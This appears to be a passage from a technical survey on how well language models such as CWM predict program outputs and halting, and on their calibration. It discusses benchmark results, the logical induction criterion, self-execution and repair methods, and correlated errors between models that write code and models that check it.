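Suppose that a model's traces of f(4) end in 4 with a total probability of 0.9, and in other values with a total of 0.1. If the model's trace and single-step probabilities are both degrees of belief that f(4) is 4, then its single-step probability of 4 should also be 0.9. Nothing in how a language model works enforces this, because the two prompts differ by a marker and the model computes its probabilities separately for each.

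The finished CWM is far less accurate in single-step prediction than with full traces, but this gap is not clear evidence of a violation, because the scores come from samples at a temperature of 0.6 and so don't measure the model's average credence in the right answer. CWM before reinforcement learning gives a cleaner comparison, because Meta ran it greedily, always taking the likeliest next token. It scored 59.1% in single-step prediction and 87.3% with full traces. The greedy trace must therefore have ended in the right value while the single-step prediction was wrong on at least 28% of the problems, or about 225 of the 800.

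Even a coherent model could produce a few such cases, because its greedy trace might be only one path among many, with most of the others ending in a different value. This can't happen if the greedy trace has more than half of the total probability, because its final value is then also the most likely value overall. CWM's steps are accurate enough that its greedy traces on these short functions probably have more than half in most cases. The sampling settings therefore can't explain most of the gap, and the probability CWM gives an answer in a single step is not the sum of the probabilities of its traces that end in that answer. Training on jumps must have narrowed this difference for the neural debugger, whose one-step answers are much more accurate.

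The single-step credences could still be well calibrated. The person who went from 14% to near certainty about f(1000) by doing some algebra could have been calibrated before and after. Similarly, a model could be right 59% of the time when it answers immediately and 87% of the time after writing a trace, with its average confidence matching its accuracy in both cases. The gap would then measure how much the extra computation helps. Extra computation doesn't explain all of CWM's incoherence, though. When CWM answers directly in ordinary text, after a few solved examples, it does 8.5 points better than in single-step prediction, with about the same amount of computation. The examples may help, but a credence about what a program returns should not depend much on the format of the question.

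Even a reasoner with little time should satisfy a weaker version of the equation. If it quickly assigns a 20% probability to a value on each of many problems, its later, fuller calculations should end in that value on about 20% of them. Otherwise it could improve its quick guesses just by learning where its own calculations usually end up. Comparing CWM's single-step probabilities with its sampled traces would test this without running any programs, so the test would work even for code that can't run. It would not detect mistakes that single-step prediction and tracing share.

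### How a wrong step leaves later steps confident

During training, the trace so far is always correct, so CWM learns to treat every earlier value as correct. Suppose that on the second pass of f(4) it writes 2 for s instead of 1. The next value is then (3 × 2 + 2) % 7, which is 1, and the last is (3 × 1 + 3) % 7, which is 6. Both calculations are correct given the earlier error, so the model would probably assign their results high probability. It then copies 6 from the row above as the return value with a probability near 1, although the correct answer is 4.

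The model's uncertainty may show only at the slip itself. Suppose the model gave 1 a probability of 0.7 there and 2 a probability of 0.3, and was nearly certain everywhere else. Then about 30% of its sampled traces will end in 6, and the vote share will reflect the uncertainty correctly. The probability of the whole trace, which is the product of its token probabilities, will also be low. The probability of the final answer alone will still be high, because it depends on a state the model has already settled. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar problem in decision tasks unrelated to code. It found that after reinforcement learning, the tokens that give a model's decision only extract it from the preceding reasoning and carry no information about confidence.

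A slip can also produce a state that no real run could reach. For example, s = 9 is impossible after the first pass, because s is then always a remainder after division by 7. The training data would contain no such state, so the argument for calibration no longer applies to the rest of the trace. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to the wrong value at the slip, none of the readings will show a problem.

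### Confidence in written code

Most measurements of calibration on code test whether a model's confidence in code it has written matches how often that code is correct. Spiess and colleagues tested this on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs, with models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, depending on the task and how confidence was measured. They tested thousands of completed lines, and only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. In one case, GPT-3.5 completed a line for clearing jobs from a scheduler with an average token probability of 91%, and the line had a known bug. Token probabilities estimate how likely a line is as a continuation, which is what the model was trained to predict, and not whether the line works.

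Some of this error is easy to correct. Platt scaling generally improved calibration, but it needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It uses them to fit a two-parameter curve that converts the model's confidence into observed accuracy. Asking the model to judge code it had already written gave inconsistent results. For line completion, adding similar solved examples to the prompt for this judgment raised the skill score from 0 to 0.15.

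Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested whether models can accurately judge the security of their own code. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 programs for 100 tasks, each designed to invite a particular vulnerability. In separate requests, the models estimated the probability that the code worked and the probability that it was secure. Siddiq and colleagues ran each program against ordinary tests and an attack. All three models were often overconfident, and their estimates of whether the code worked were consistently worse calibrated than their estimates of whether it was secure. Calibration was worse in larger projects with many files.

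If anything, the comparison favored the models' estimates of whether code worked over their estimates of whether it was secure. The security question told the models to assume that the code passed its tests, but Siddiq and colleagues counted a program as secure only if it did pass them, which should have made the models look more overconfident about security. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that models struggle to judge whether code works because that depends on complicated behavior when it runs. If they are right, training on traces ought to help models calibrate this kind of confidence, but the study included no trace-trained model.

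### Confidence in predicted outputs

The closest study to the question of what a program returns is by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, who tested six general models on CruxEval-O and on REval, a benchmark that also asks about the middle of a run. Each model gave an answer and the percentage chance that it was correct. Wang and colleagues report a figure that they call ECE, but it is the average gap between the confidence in each single answer and its result, with no grouping. For the model with 0.9s and 0.6s, that figure would be 0.37, compared with a true ECE of 0.05. The Brier scores are easier to interpret, because a model that always said 50% would score 0.25:

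| Model | CruxEval-O | REval: output | REval: a variable's value | REval: next line to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.257 | 0.105 | 0.182 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 | 0.046 | 0.114 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.420 | 0.048 | 0.121 | 0.319 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.418 | 0.303 | 0.407 | 0.577 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.477 | 0.277 | 0.613 | 0.764 |

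On CruxEval-O, every model except DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than it would have by always giving 50% confidence. DeepSeek-R1's score is excellent, but a model that is nearly always right can get such a score by being confident every time, so it is weak evidence that the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. The models scored worst at predicting the next line that will run, which is the question closest to what a trace-trained model practices. Even DeepSeek-R1 did little better on it than a constant 50%. When Wang and colleagues told the models to imagine that their answer was wrong and then reconsider, DeepSeek-V3's score on CruxEval-O improved from 0.257 to 0.194 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.477 to 0.352, but DeepSeek-R1's stayed the same. The large difference between the Qwen models' two output scores has no obvious explanation, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

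Several of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none of them learned mainly from traces. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) comes closer to trace training. It fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that AI agents wrote for 17 machine-learning tasks, together with what each program printed when it ran. Given a new program, the model predicts the error message, the training log and the final score, but it never sees the program's intermediate states. Its first output token names the type of error or indicates that there is none, and the paper uses that token's probability as the model's confidence.

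When 1,700 new programs were sorted into five groups by the model's confidence, its predictions of the error type, printed output and score all matched the real run more often as confidence rose. An AI agent then used the model and ran a program for real only when confidence fell below a threshold. This cut running time by 30% to 40% and broadly maintained the quality of the agent's work. In a separate comparison, this method used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random, with similar results.

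This is good evidence that the confidence puts predictions in a useful order. The agent needs only that order, because Ko and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial. It doesn't show that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. The conditions were also about as favorable to calibration as they can be, because the model learned by next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning, and the test programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. Only 41% of the training programs ran cleanly, so the model would probably predict too many crashes for a careful programmer whose programs ran cleanly 90% of the time. On three tasks left out of training, its predicted output matched the real one 53% of the time, compared with 78% on familiar tasks.

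### The standard of a market that nobody can beat

ECE and the Brier score are averages over one set of questions, so a model can score well while still making systematic mistakes. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, defines a much stricter standard, under which no reasonably fast betting strategy can exploit a pattern in a reasoner's mistakes for unlimited profit.

"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner as a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for claims such as "f(1000) is 3". A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a credence. A slow and reliable process proves more and more claims. A trader is a computer program that reads each day's prices and decides which shares to buy or sell at those prices. Its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

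Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares on a given day under every combination of outcomes for the open claims that is consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and combinations, its losses never exceed a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. They prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion, though theirs is far too slow to be practical.

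Suppose the market prices "f(n) is 3" at 14 cents for every n. Since f repeats every 42 passes and f(34) is 3, a trader can buy shares for n = 34, 76, 118 and so on, and make 86 cents on each. To avoid this, the market must eventually price those claims near $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it will do so in a timely way for any pattern of provable claims that an efficient program can list, even if proving each claim separately would take far longer. A good reasoner about programs that haven't been run should likewise become confident in such claims before anyone has finished the calculation.

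The criterion also implies a form of calibration. If the market keeps pricing claims near 90 cents and only 80% of them come true, a trader can sell those shares for an average profit of 10 cents each. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for an efficiently listed series of claims that all eventually get settled, if infinitely many have prices in a given range and the share of those that come true approaches a limit, the limit lies in that range. If no efficient method can find a pattern in the claims, the prices approach the frequency with which the claims come true, such as 10% for each possible value of a digit far out in π.

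All these guarantees concern the long run. A trader can't make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days, so no finite record of mistakes violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets it. A reasoner could price every claim at random for a million days and still meet the criterion. A language model makes a finite number of predictions in its lifetime, so the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular set of them.

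It also describes a reasoner that keeps revising its probabilities forever as new proofs come in. A trained model has fixed weights, so the probability it assigns in a single step to "f(1000) is 3" doesn't change over time. Longer reasoning might serve the same purpose as more time, but CWM's context is limited, and nobody has shown that such a model's probabilities become more accurate as it writes more.

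The idea of a trader is still useful on a finite test. On CruxEval-O, Rahmani found CWM wrong on about 22% of string outputs and 7% of the others. A model that gave every answer a probability of 86% would have an ECE of almost zero on that test. But a trader could sell shares in the string answers at 86 cents and make about 8 cents on each, on average, since only 78% of them are right. Buying shares in the other answers at the same price would make about 7 cents each. One could write many simple rules like these, based on a program's length, data types or number of loops, and test whether any of them makes money from a model's credences on programs it has not seen. If none did, the model would be calibrated in a more useful sense than ECE can show, though only against the rules tried.

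## What can these models say about whether a program halts?

A program has an output to predict only if it finishes, and some programs never do. This function looks much like f:

```
def h(n):
    s = 0
    while s != n:
        s = (3*s + 1) % 7
    return s
```

The function h(n) keeps changing s until s equals n. From 0, s goes to 1, 4, 6, 5 and 2, and then back to 0. So h(n) halts if n is 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6, but h(3) runs forever because s never reaches 3. The same happens for any n below 0 or above 6.

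### What a trace can show

Running h on 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 would produce six complete traces and no sign that another input might make it run forever. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (Fathi, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a program can halt on any finite number of test runs and still run forever on another input. Running h(3) for an hour wouldn't show that it never halts either, because a slow program would look the same. *CWM* gives both reasons for treating termination as a question that traces alone can't answer.

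The exception is a deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state, because it must then repeat everything it did since the last time. After six passes of h(3), s is 0 again, n is still 3 and the program is back at the top of the loop, so a short trace is enough to prove that it never halts. But many endless runs never repeat a state. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loop that runs while x is not zero and only adds 1 to y. If x starts at 1, y has a new value on every pass, but the description "x is 1" stays true. The paper's tool, Pulse∞, searches for descriptions that repeat in this way.

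All the recordings that CWM learned from are finite, and Meta discarded the longest contest runs. If CWM traced h(3), its format would have no row to show that the call never ends, and it would probably go on until it ran out of room. That would be poor evidence of an infinite loop, because CWM has also run out of room on programs that halt. In single-step prediction, CWM's probabilities only cover the values h(3) might return, so they could add up to 100% even though h(3) never returns. Beck and colleagues note that CWM's format doesn't let it predict termination, and their neural debugger has an exit code for infinite loops.

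### What Turing's result rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) notes that Rice's theorem later extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, such as whether two programs always give the same output. No training method can therefore produce a model that answers all such questions correctly.

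The theorem rules out a single method that answers every case correctly. It doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to judge, and a few lines of arithmetic were enough for h. It also allows methods that sometimes answer "unknown", as verification tools do, or that are occasionally wrong.

Programmers usually want to know whether a program halts on every input, which is harder to determine than whether it halts on one. If h(4) halts, running it will eventually confirm this. But Vanegue and colleagues note that no algorithm can list all the programs that halt on every input, or all the programs that don't. These results assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a deterministic program on it must either halt or repeat a state, but this rarely helps in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

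### HaltEval-prelim

Meta's researchers expected language models to have difficulty predicting whether a program halts, because the problem is undecidable. To test this, they built a preliminary benchmark, HaltEval-prelim, from C programs in the International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) and a public database of termination problems. Llama 3 70B translated the programs into Python, and the researchers checked by hand that each program's label, halting or non-halting, was still correct. The benchmark has 115 programs that halt on every input and 115 that run forever on at least one.

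A model must answer either that the program halts or that a particular call, such as h(3), never returns. To check a claim that a call never returns, the researchers run the call and accept the answer if it is still running after 5 seconds. They reject the answer if the program is labelled as halting, however slow the call is. A model can still get credit for naming a call that is merely slow if the program runs forever on some other input, so the scores may be slightly too high but not too low.

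| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | not available |

Always answering "halts" would score 0.50. Guessing at random scores less, because a "never halts" answer must also include a suitable input. A model that guessed at random and named a suitable input half the time would score 0.375, so CWM's direct answers were about as good as guesses.

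Nearly all of the success came from reasoning. In one example, CWM works through several inputs before it concludes that a program halts on all of them. Its training on traces might help with that kind of work, but the scores don't show that it did. Qwen3-32B, which is the same size and had no comparable training on traces, did better than CWM with the first two methods and equally well with reasoning. This is weak evidence against a benefit from traces, because the two models differ in many other ways. Both scored 0.94 with reasoning, which means each was wrong on about 14 programs, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

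Meta's researchers were surprised by the high scores and warn that the programs are small and self-contained. Such benchmarks are also easier than the theorem might suggest, because a program gets a label only if someone has already worked out whether it halts. The original C programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables did not lower scores on HaltEval-prelim, which makes it less likely that the models simply recalled the programs.

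### Against verification tools

Sultan and colleagues gave five models all 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. The tasks are C programs averaging about 6,000 tokens, and about 66% of them halt on every input. A model could answer "halts", "never halts" (on some input) or "unknown". If it answered "never halts", it also had to supply a proof, a graph showing how the program enters a cycle it can repeat forever. A verification tool, UAutomizer, checked the proofs.

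The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "halts" | +2 |
| Correct "never halts" with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correct "never halts" without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "never halts" | −16 |
| Wrong "halts" | −32 |

The test therefore partly measures calibration. If a model assigns probability p to a program halting, its expected score for answering "halts" is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "never halts" is also about 94% if the proof is certain to be valid, but it rises to about 98% if only 31% of the model's proofs are valid, as with CWM.

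Sultan and colleagues scored each model on single answers and then on groups of ten answers, counting a group as "unknown" unless all its verdicts agreed. The maximum score was 4,079.

| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | "Unknown" after ten | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% | 41% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% | 31% |
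| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% | 27% |

(The last column is the share of correct "never halts" answers that came with a valid proof.) The three best tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. The comparison is rough because the models used far more computing power than the tools, but Sultan and colleagues used only one checker to validate proofs, while the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers does.

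Requiring agreement raised every model's score, so disagreement between a model's answers was a useful sign that one of them might be wrong.

Sultan and colleagues attribute CWM's lead over Qwen3-32B on single answers to its answering "unknown" more often, in 6% of cases against 2%. CWM's F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were almost the same as Qwen3-32B's, at 0.91 against 0.90 for programs that halt and 0.80 against 0.78 for those that don't. CWM may be somewhat better at identifying programs it can't classify, but this comparison can't show whether trace training is the reason.

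### Verdicts and proofs

The best models gave a valid proof for only about four in ten of their correct "never halts" verdicts. Most of the rejected proofs had the right form but did not describe a real endless run of the program. Sultan and colleagues then asked for a simpler answer, a condition on the inputs for which the program never halts. For h, it would be "n is 3, below 0 or above 6". They tested three models on 40 short programs with at most two inputs and counted only exact matches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% right on the first attempt, Qwen3-32B 85% and CWM 82%. On the same programs, the three models gave valid proof graphs 75% to 80% of the time, so they did much better at proofs when the programs were short. Scores on the full set also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5 made many of its mistakes on multithreaded programs.

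The models did not have to prove that a program halts. The standard proof uses a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't go on falling forever. For f, this is n − i, which falls by 1 each time and stops at the end of the loop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this harder example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
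    y = y + 1
```

If y starts at −3, x grows for three passes before it begins to fall, so x is not a ranking function by itself. The proof needs two phases. While y is negative or zero, −y falls on each pass. Once y is positive, x falls on each pass until the loop ends.

Li and colleagues used a language model to propose ranking functions and UAutomizer to check them, sending any errors back to the model for another attempt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their system proved that 333 of 358 halting programs halt, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of the 2026 competition. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes a similar system in which the model guesses a limit on the number of times a loop runs. A wrong guess in either system wastes some time but doesn't produce a false verdict, because the formal check rejects it. The model's estimate of how likely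 a program is to halt matters mainly when the search for a proof fails.

Bugs from real software are also hard for the tools. Fathi and colleagues tested six of them on 117 programs based on real infinite-loop bugs and their fixes. One program has a loop that counts down an unsigned number and runs while that number is at least 0. An unsigned number can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives a huge positive number and the loop continues. Two tools proved that this program never halts, three reached no verdict, and PROTON wrongly reported that it halts.

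### One program in a thousand

Half of the programs in HaltEval-prelim run forever on some input. In ordinary software, according to *CWM*, there are typically hundreds or thousands of halting loops for every one that doesn't halt. Suppose that one program in 1,000 never halts, and that a judge is right 94% of the time on each kind. Out of 100,000 programs, the judge would give these verdicts:

| | Never halts (100) | Halts (99,900) |
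|---|---|---|
| Judge says "never halts" | 94 | 5,994 |
| Judge says "halts" | 6 | 93,906 |

Of the judge's 6,088 "never halts" verdicts, 94 (about 1.5%) are correct. On a test with equal numbers of halting and non-halting programs, 94% of its "never halts" verdicts would be correct.

A "never halts" verdict is about 15.7 times (0.94/0.06) as likely for a program that never halts as for one that does. On a balanced test, the odds that a program never halts start at 1 to 1, so the verdict raises them to 15.7 to 1, a probability of 94%. In ordinary software, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the verdict raises them only to about 1 to 64.

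A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on HaltEval-prelim and still be badly overconfident about "never halts" in ordinary software. It would distinguish the two kinds of program equally well in both settings, but its starting odds would be wrong for ordinary software. Anyone who knows the true proportion can correct for this by multiplying the model's odds by the new starting odds, here 1/999. The correction works only if halting and non-halting programs each look much the same in the test as in practice, which is doubtful when the test programs are so small.

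The benchmark is also too small to show that a model would be reliable in ordinary use. The published score of 0.94 combines results on halting and non-halting programs, so CWM's false-alarm rate could be well below 6%. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 2.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the benchmark's 115 halting programs. At that rate it would raise about 2,600 false alarms in the example, against at most 100 real ones. For at least half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% or less.

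In theory, Pulse∞'s method produces no false alarms except those caused by wrong assumptions about outside code. Vanegue and colleagues report that it raised 287 alerts on 50 million lines of open-source software. Of these, 39 were bugs, or about one in seven, and another 36 were loops that programmers had meant to run forever, such as one that waits for the next event in a queue. A model could correctly predict that such a program never halts, and the programmer would have nothing to fix.

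The right starting odds that a program never halts also depend on why someone is asking. One in 1,000 might suit a scan of a whole codebase, but not a program that normally takes a minute and has now been running for an hour. A credence of 94% from a balanced test may be far too high for the scan and too low for the slow program.

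## Can a model predict what its own code will do?

Most of the tests so far used programs that someone else had written. In self-execution, a model predicts the output of code it wrote itself. A model that does this reliably can check its work even when running the code would be slow or impossible. But its own code may be especially hard to predict, because whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to overlook the mistake when it rereads the code.

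### Faulty programs that look right

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied "counterfeits", their name for wrong programs that could pass for right ones. They sampled many solutions from three open families of code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder) and kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check. On HumanEval, for example, a wrong program had to pass at least 10% of the tests. On interview problems from LeetCode, it had to finish in time without crashing. Their test sets had five correct programs and five counterfeits for every problem.

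In the first test, models judged whether each program did what its description said. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to call counterfeits correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and was not biased toward either answer. How easily a model could solve a problem was almost unrelated to how well it judged solutions to that problem.

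In the second task, the models had to predict a program's output without seeing the problem description. They did much worse when the counterfeit's output was wrong, often giving the output of a correct program instead. Some did this more often than they gave the counterfeit's actual output. For example, one function meant to check whether brackets match starts by returning False if the text contains ")", so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 reasoned that the condition did not apply because the ")" came after a "(". That rule would make sense in a working bracket checker, but this code doesn't implement it.

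The third task was to repair a counterfeit, and the models were told only that it was wrong. In most settings, and for most problems, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder were more likely to succeed by writing a new program than by repairing the faulty one.

Gu and colleagues found no evidence that a model did worse on its own counterfeits (plausible but incorrect programs) than on those of other models. Every model had trouble spotting the faults. The researchers did not test GPT-4 on its own code, so the result comes from weaker models.

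### Finding the input that breaks the code

Models have since become much better at predicting the output of short functions, but they still miss faults in their own code. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects. The first change in each pair worked as intended but introduced a defect, which the second fixed, typically about three months later. They gave coding agents the first task and then ran two sets of tests on the result, one for the task and one for the defect.

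Eleven models completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average. They completed it without the defect 14.8% of the time, so about three in four of their successful solutions contained the defect. Claude Opus 5 did this most often, at 24.5%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues chose tasks on which human programmers and reviewers had already missed something.

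One task involved a Python generator, an object that gives out its values only once. The obvious solution read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. Storing the values in a tuple, a one-line change, would have fixed this, but all eleven models missed it. Five of the models had avoided only 19.9% of the defects on their own, but they fixed 91.2% when Patel and colleagues described the defects to them.

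The agents in this test could run their code and were not asked to predict its output, but they did not think to try a particular input. Being able to say exactly what a program does with a generator doesn't help a model that never considers generators. Asking the models to think about unstated edge cases helped the two strongest of the three models tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of tasks completed without the defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, while its success on the original tasks fell by about two points. Asking an agent to review its finished work reduced success on the original tasks more. Claude Opus 5's share of tasks completed without the defect rose from 24.5% to 35.8%, but its success on the original tasks fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of its changes broke working code.

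### Training a model to simulate its own solutions

Maimon and colleagues trained models to predict outputs and then used the predictions to improve the models' answers to programming contest problems. They first used Qwen3-32B, much as Meta had, to write natural-language traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions. They told Qwen that a program might have bugs or might not do what its names suggested, and that it should follow the recorded run regardless. The traces should therefore describe what faulty code actually does, which Gu and colleagues had found models getting wrong.

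Adding these traces to the fine-tuning data raised the CruxEval-O score of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 75.5%. Maimon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 examples. The model received a contest program and an input, reasoned in prose, and predicted what the program would print. The reward was 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.

For contest programs, the second stage, reinforcement learning, mattered most. A version of CWM fine-tuned on the traces predicted 30.3% of outputs correctly on one test set and 38.4% on another, and reinforcement learning raised these scores to 89.6% and 89.2%. The traces still helped, especially in smaller models. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.7% on the first test set with traces in its training and 75.7% without them, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 66.4% with traces and 57.1% without.

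To test self-execution, Maimon and colleagues trained a version of CWM both to solve contest problems and to predict outputs. They compared it with the CWM that Meta had released and with a version trained only to predict outputs:

| Version of CWM | Outputs predicted, CodeContests | Outputs predicted, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Meta | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Trained to solve and predict | 80.2% | 86.5% |
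| Trained only to predict | 85.0% | 88.6% |

The middle row is the clearest result for self-execution because that version predicted the output of its own solutions. The paper presents the whole comparison as one of self-execution but does not make clear whose solutions the other two versions received. Learning both skills lowered accuracy by a few points compared with learning only to predict.

Maimon and colleagues conclude that models can reliably predict what their own code will do, and they contrast this with the earlier findings of Gu and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Gu and colleagues found that models struggled with faulty programs, and the scores in the table combine faulty programs with correct ones. Maimon and colleagues include wrong solutions in the test as often as models produce them, but give no separate score for them. For example, if 60 of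 every 100 programs are correct, a model that predicts the outputs of 95% of the correct programs but only 57.5% of the faulty ones will score 80% overall.

The training also gives some reason to suspect such a gap. In the reinforcement learning stage, Maimon and colleagues kept only correct solutions, so a model could earn some of its rewards by working out what a program was for and giving the answer that a correct program would give. Nothing in this stage penalized that mistake, which GPT-4 made with the bracket checker.

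### Choosing among candidate solutions

A contest problem usually comes with one to four example tests, each with an input and the expected output. In the simpler of their two methods, Maimon and colleagues have the model write several solutions and predict what each will print for the example inputs. They submit the solution with the most predictions that match the expected outputs, breaking ties at random.

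Suppose the examples give 4 as the answer for the input 4, and 3 as the answer for the input 34. If the model predicts that one candidate will print 4 and 6 and another will print 4 and 3, it submits the second. The problem includes the right answers for these inputs, so the model only has to predict what the code prints.

Simulating candidate solutions on the examples in the prompt can help a model choose among them, because models often submit code that fails those examples. Qwen3-32B's first attempt passed the examples on only 56.3% of the CodeContests problems, while at least one of its ten attempts passed them on 79.0%. Choosing by simulation raised solve rates by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single solution, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives a maximum of 5.5 points. It also did better than always choosing the shortest answer, which needs no simulation.

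Maimon and colleagues compared this with a method that chose in the same way but actually ran the code. The difference was small for CWM and larger for Qwen2.5-7B, though it shrank for Qwen when a copy trained only to predict outputs did the checking. They suspect that a small model has trouble learning both to solve problems and to simulate solutions.

### Repairing a solution from its predicted output

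In the second method, the model can revise a single solution. It writes the code, then predicts the code's output on each example test. Given the problem, the code, the expected outputs and its predictions, it either submits the code or writes a new version and repeats the process, with up to ten versions in all.

Each step is a separate prompt. When the model predicts an output, the prompt contains only the code and the input, not the problem, the expected output or the reasoning that led to the code. If the prompt included the expected output, the model might well repeat it, and if it included the earlier reasoning, the model might predict what the code was intended to do rather than what it does.

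In one example, the task is to decide whether someone typing a given text could end up with another text by pressing backspace in place of some letters. The model's first solution did not allow for pressing backspace when there was nothing left to delete. The model predicted that this code would answer "NO" every time, although some of the expected answers were "YES". It used the mismatch to identify the missing case and removed the faulty check. Its predictions for the new version matched the expected answers, and it submitted that version.

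Maimon and colleagues trained this version of CWM with feedback from real runs and switched to predicted outputs only when they tested it. These are the shares of problems it solved in a single attempt, which here includes all the repairs:

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Meta, no feedback | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| Further trained on contest problems, no feedback | 60.8% | 61.0% |
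| Trained to repair, predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Trained to repair, real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted outputs gave about half the gain that real outputs did. The gain was modest, at 2.4 points on 282 CodeContests problems and 1.3 points on 287 LiveCodeBench problems.

The repair method also has a drawback that isn't visible in the final scores. On CodeContests, the model's first solutions were correct 57.8% of the time, three percentage points lower than those of the version trained only to solve problems. Repairs fixed a wrong solution on 10.4% of problems but broke a correct one on 5.0%, or about one in twelve of the solutions that were initially correct.

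Models without this training did worse when they followed the same procedure of writing, checking and repairing code. Qwen3-32B's solve rate fell from 44.7% to 34.1% on CodeContests and from 58.6% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench. Meta's CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4 points on the same benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues read some of the attempts and saw models predicting outputs badly and ignoring the feedback. The procedure therefore doesn't help by itself, and a model whose predictions are often wrong will try to repair code that already works.

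Better simulation alone can't raise the scores much. Even with real outputs, the final solutions passed the example tests on 86.1% of the CodeContests problems but solved only 65.3%, because contests also use hidden tests. On at least one problem in five, the code passed every example but failed on an input the model had not tried. Patel and colleagues found the same kind of failure in larger projects.

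### When the writer and the checker share a mistake

These methods are most useful if the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 40 are wrong. An independent checker that accepts every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones will accept 4 wrong solutions. Now suppose half of the wrong solutions come from a misreading of the problem that the checker shares. The checker accepts all 20 of those and 2 of the other 20, so it accepts 22 wrong solutions.

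| | Wrong solutions accepted | All solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Half of the faults shared | 22 | 82 | 27% |

Someone who assumed that the checker's errors were independent of the model's coding errors would be 94% confident in each accepted solution, when only 73% are right. Testing the checker on other people's faulty programs might not reveal the problem, because the checker could miss 10% of the faults there but 55% of the faults in its own model's code.

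A second check would not help much either if it shares the writer's misreading. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss only 1%, and would let through less than one wrong solution in the 100. If both share the misreading, they still let through 20. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about using one AI model to review another's code. When two checkers tend to miss the same faults, their joint miss rate is close to that of one checker and far above the product of their individual miss rates.

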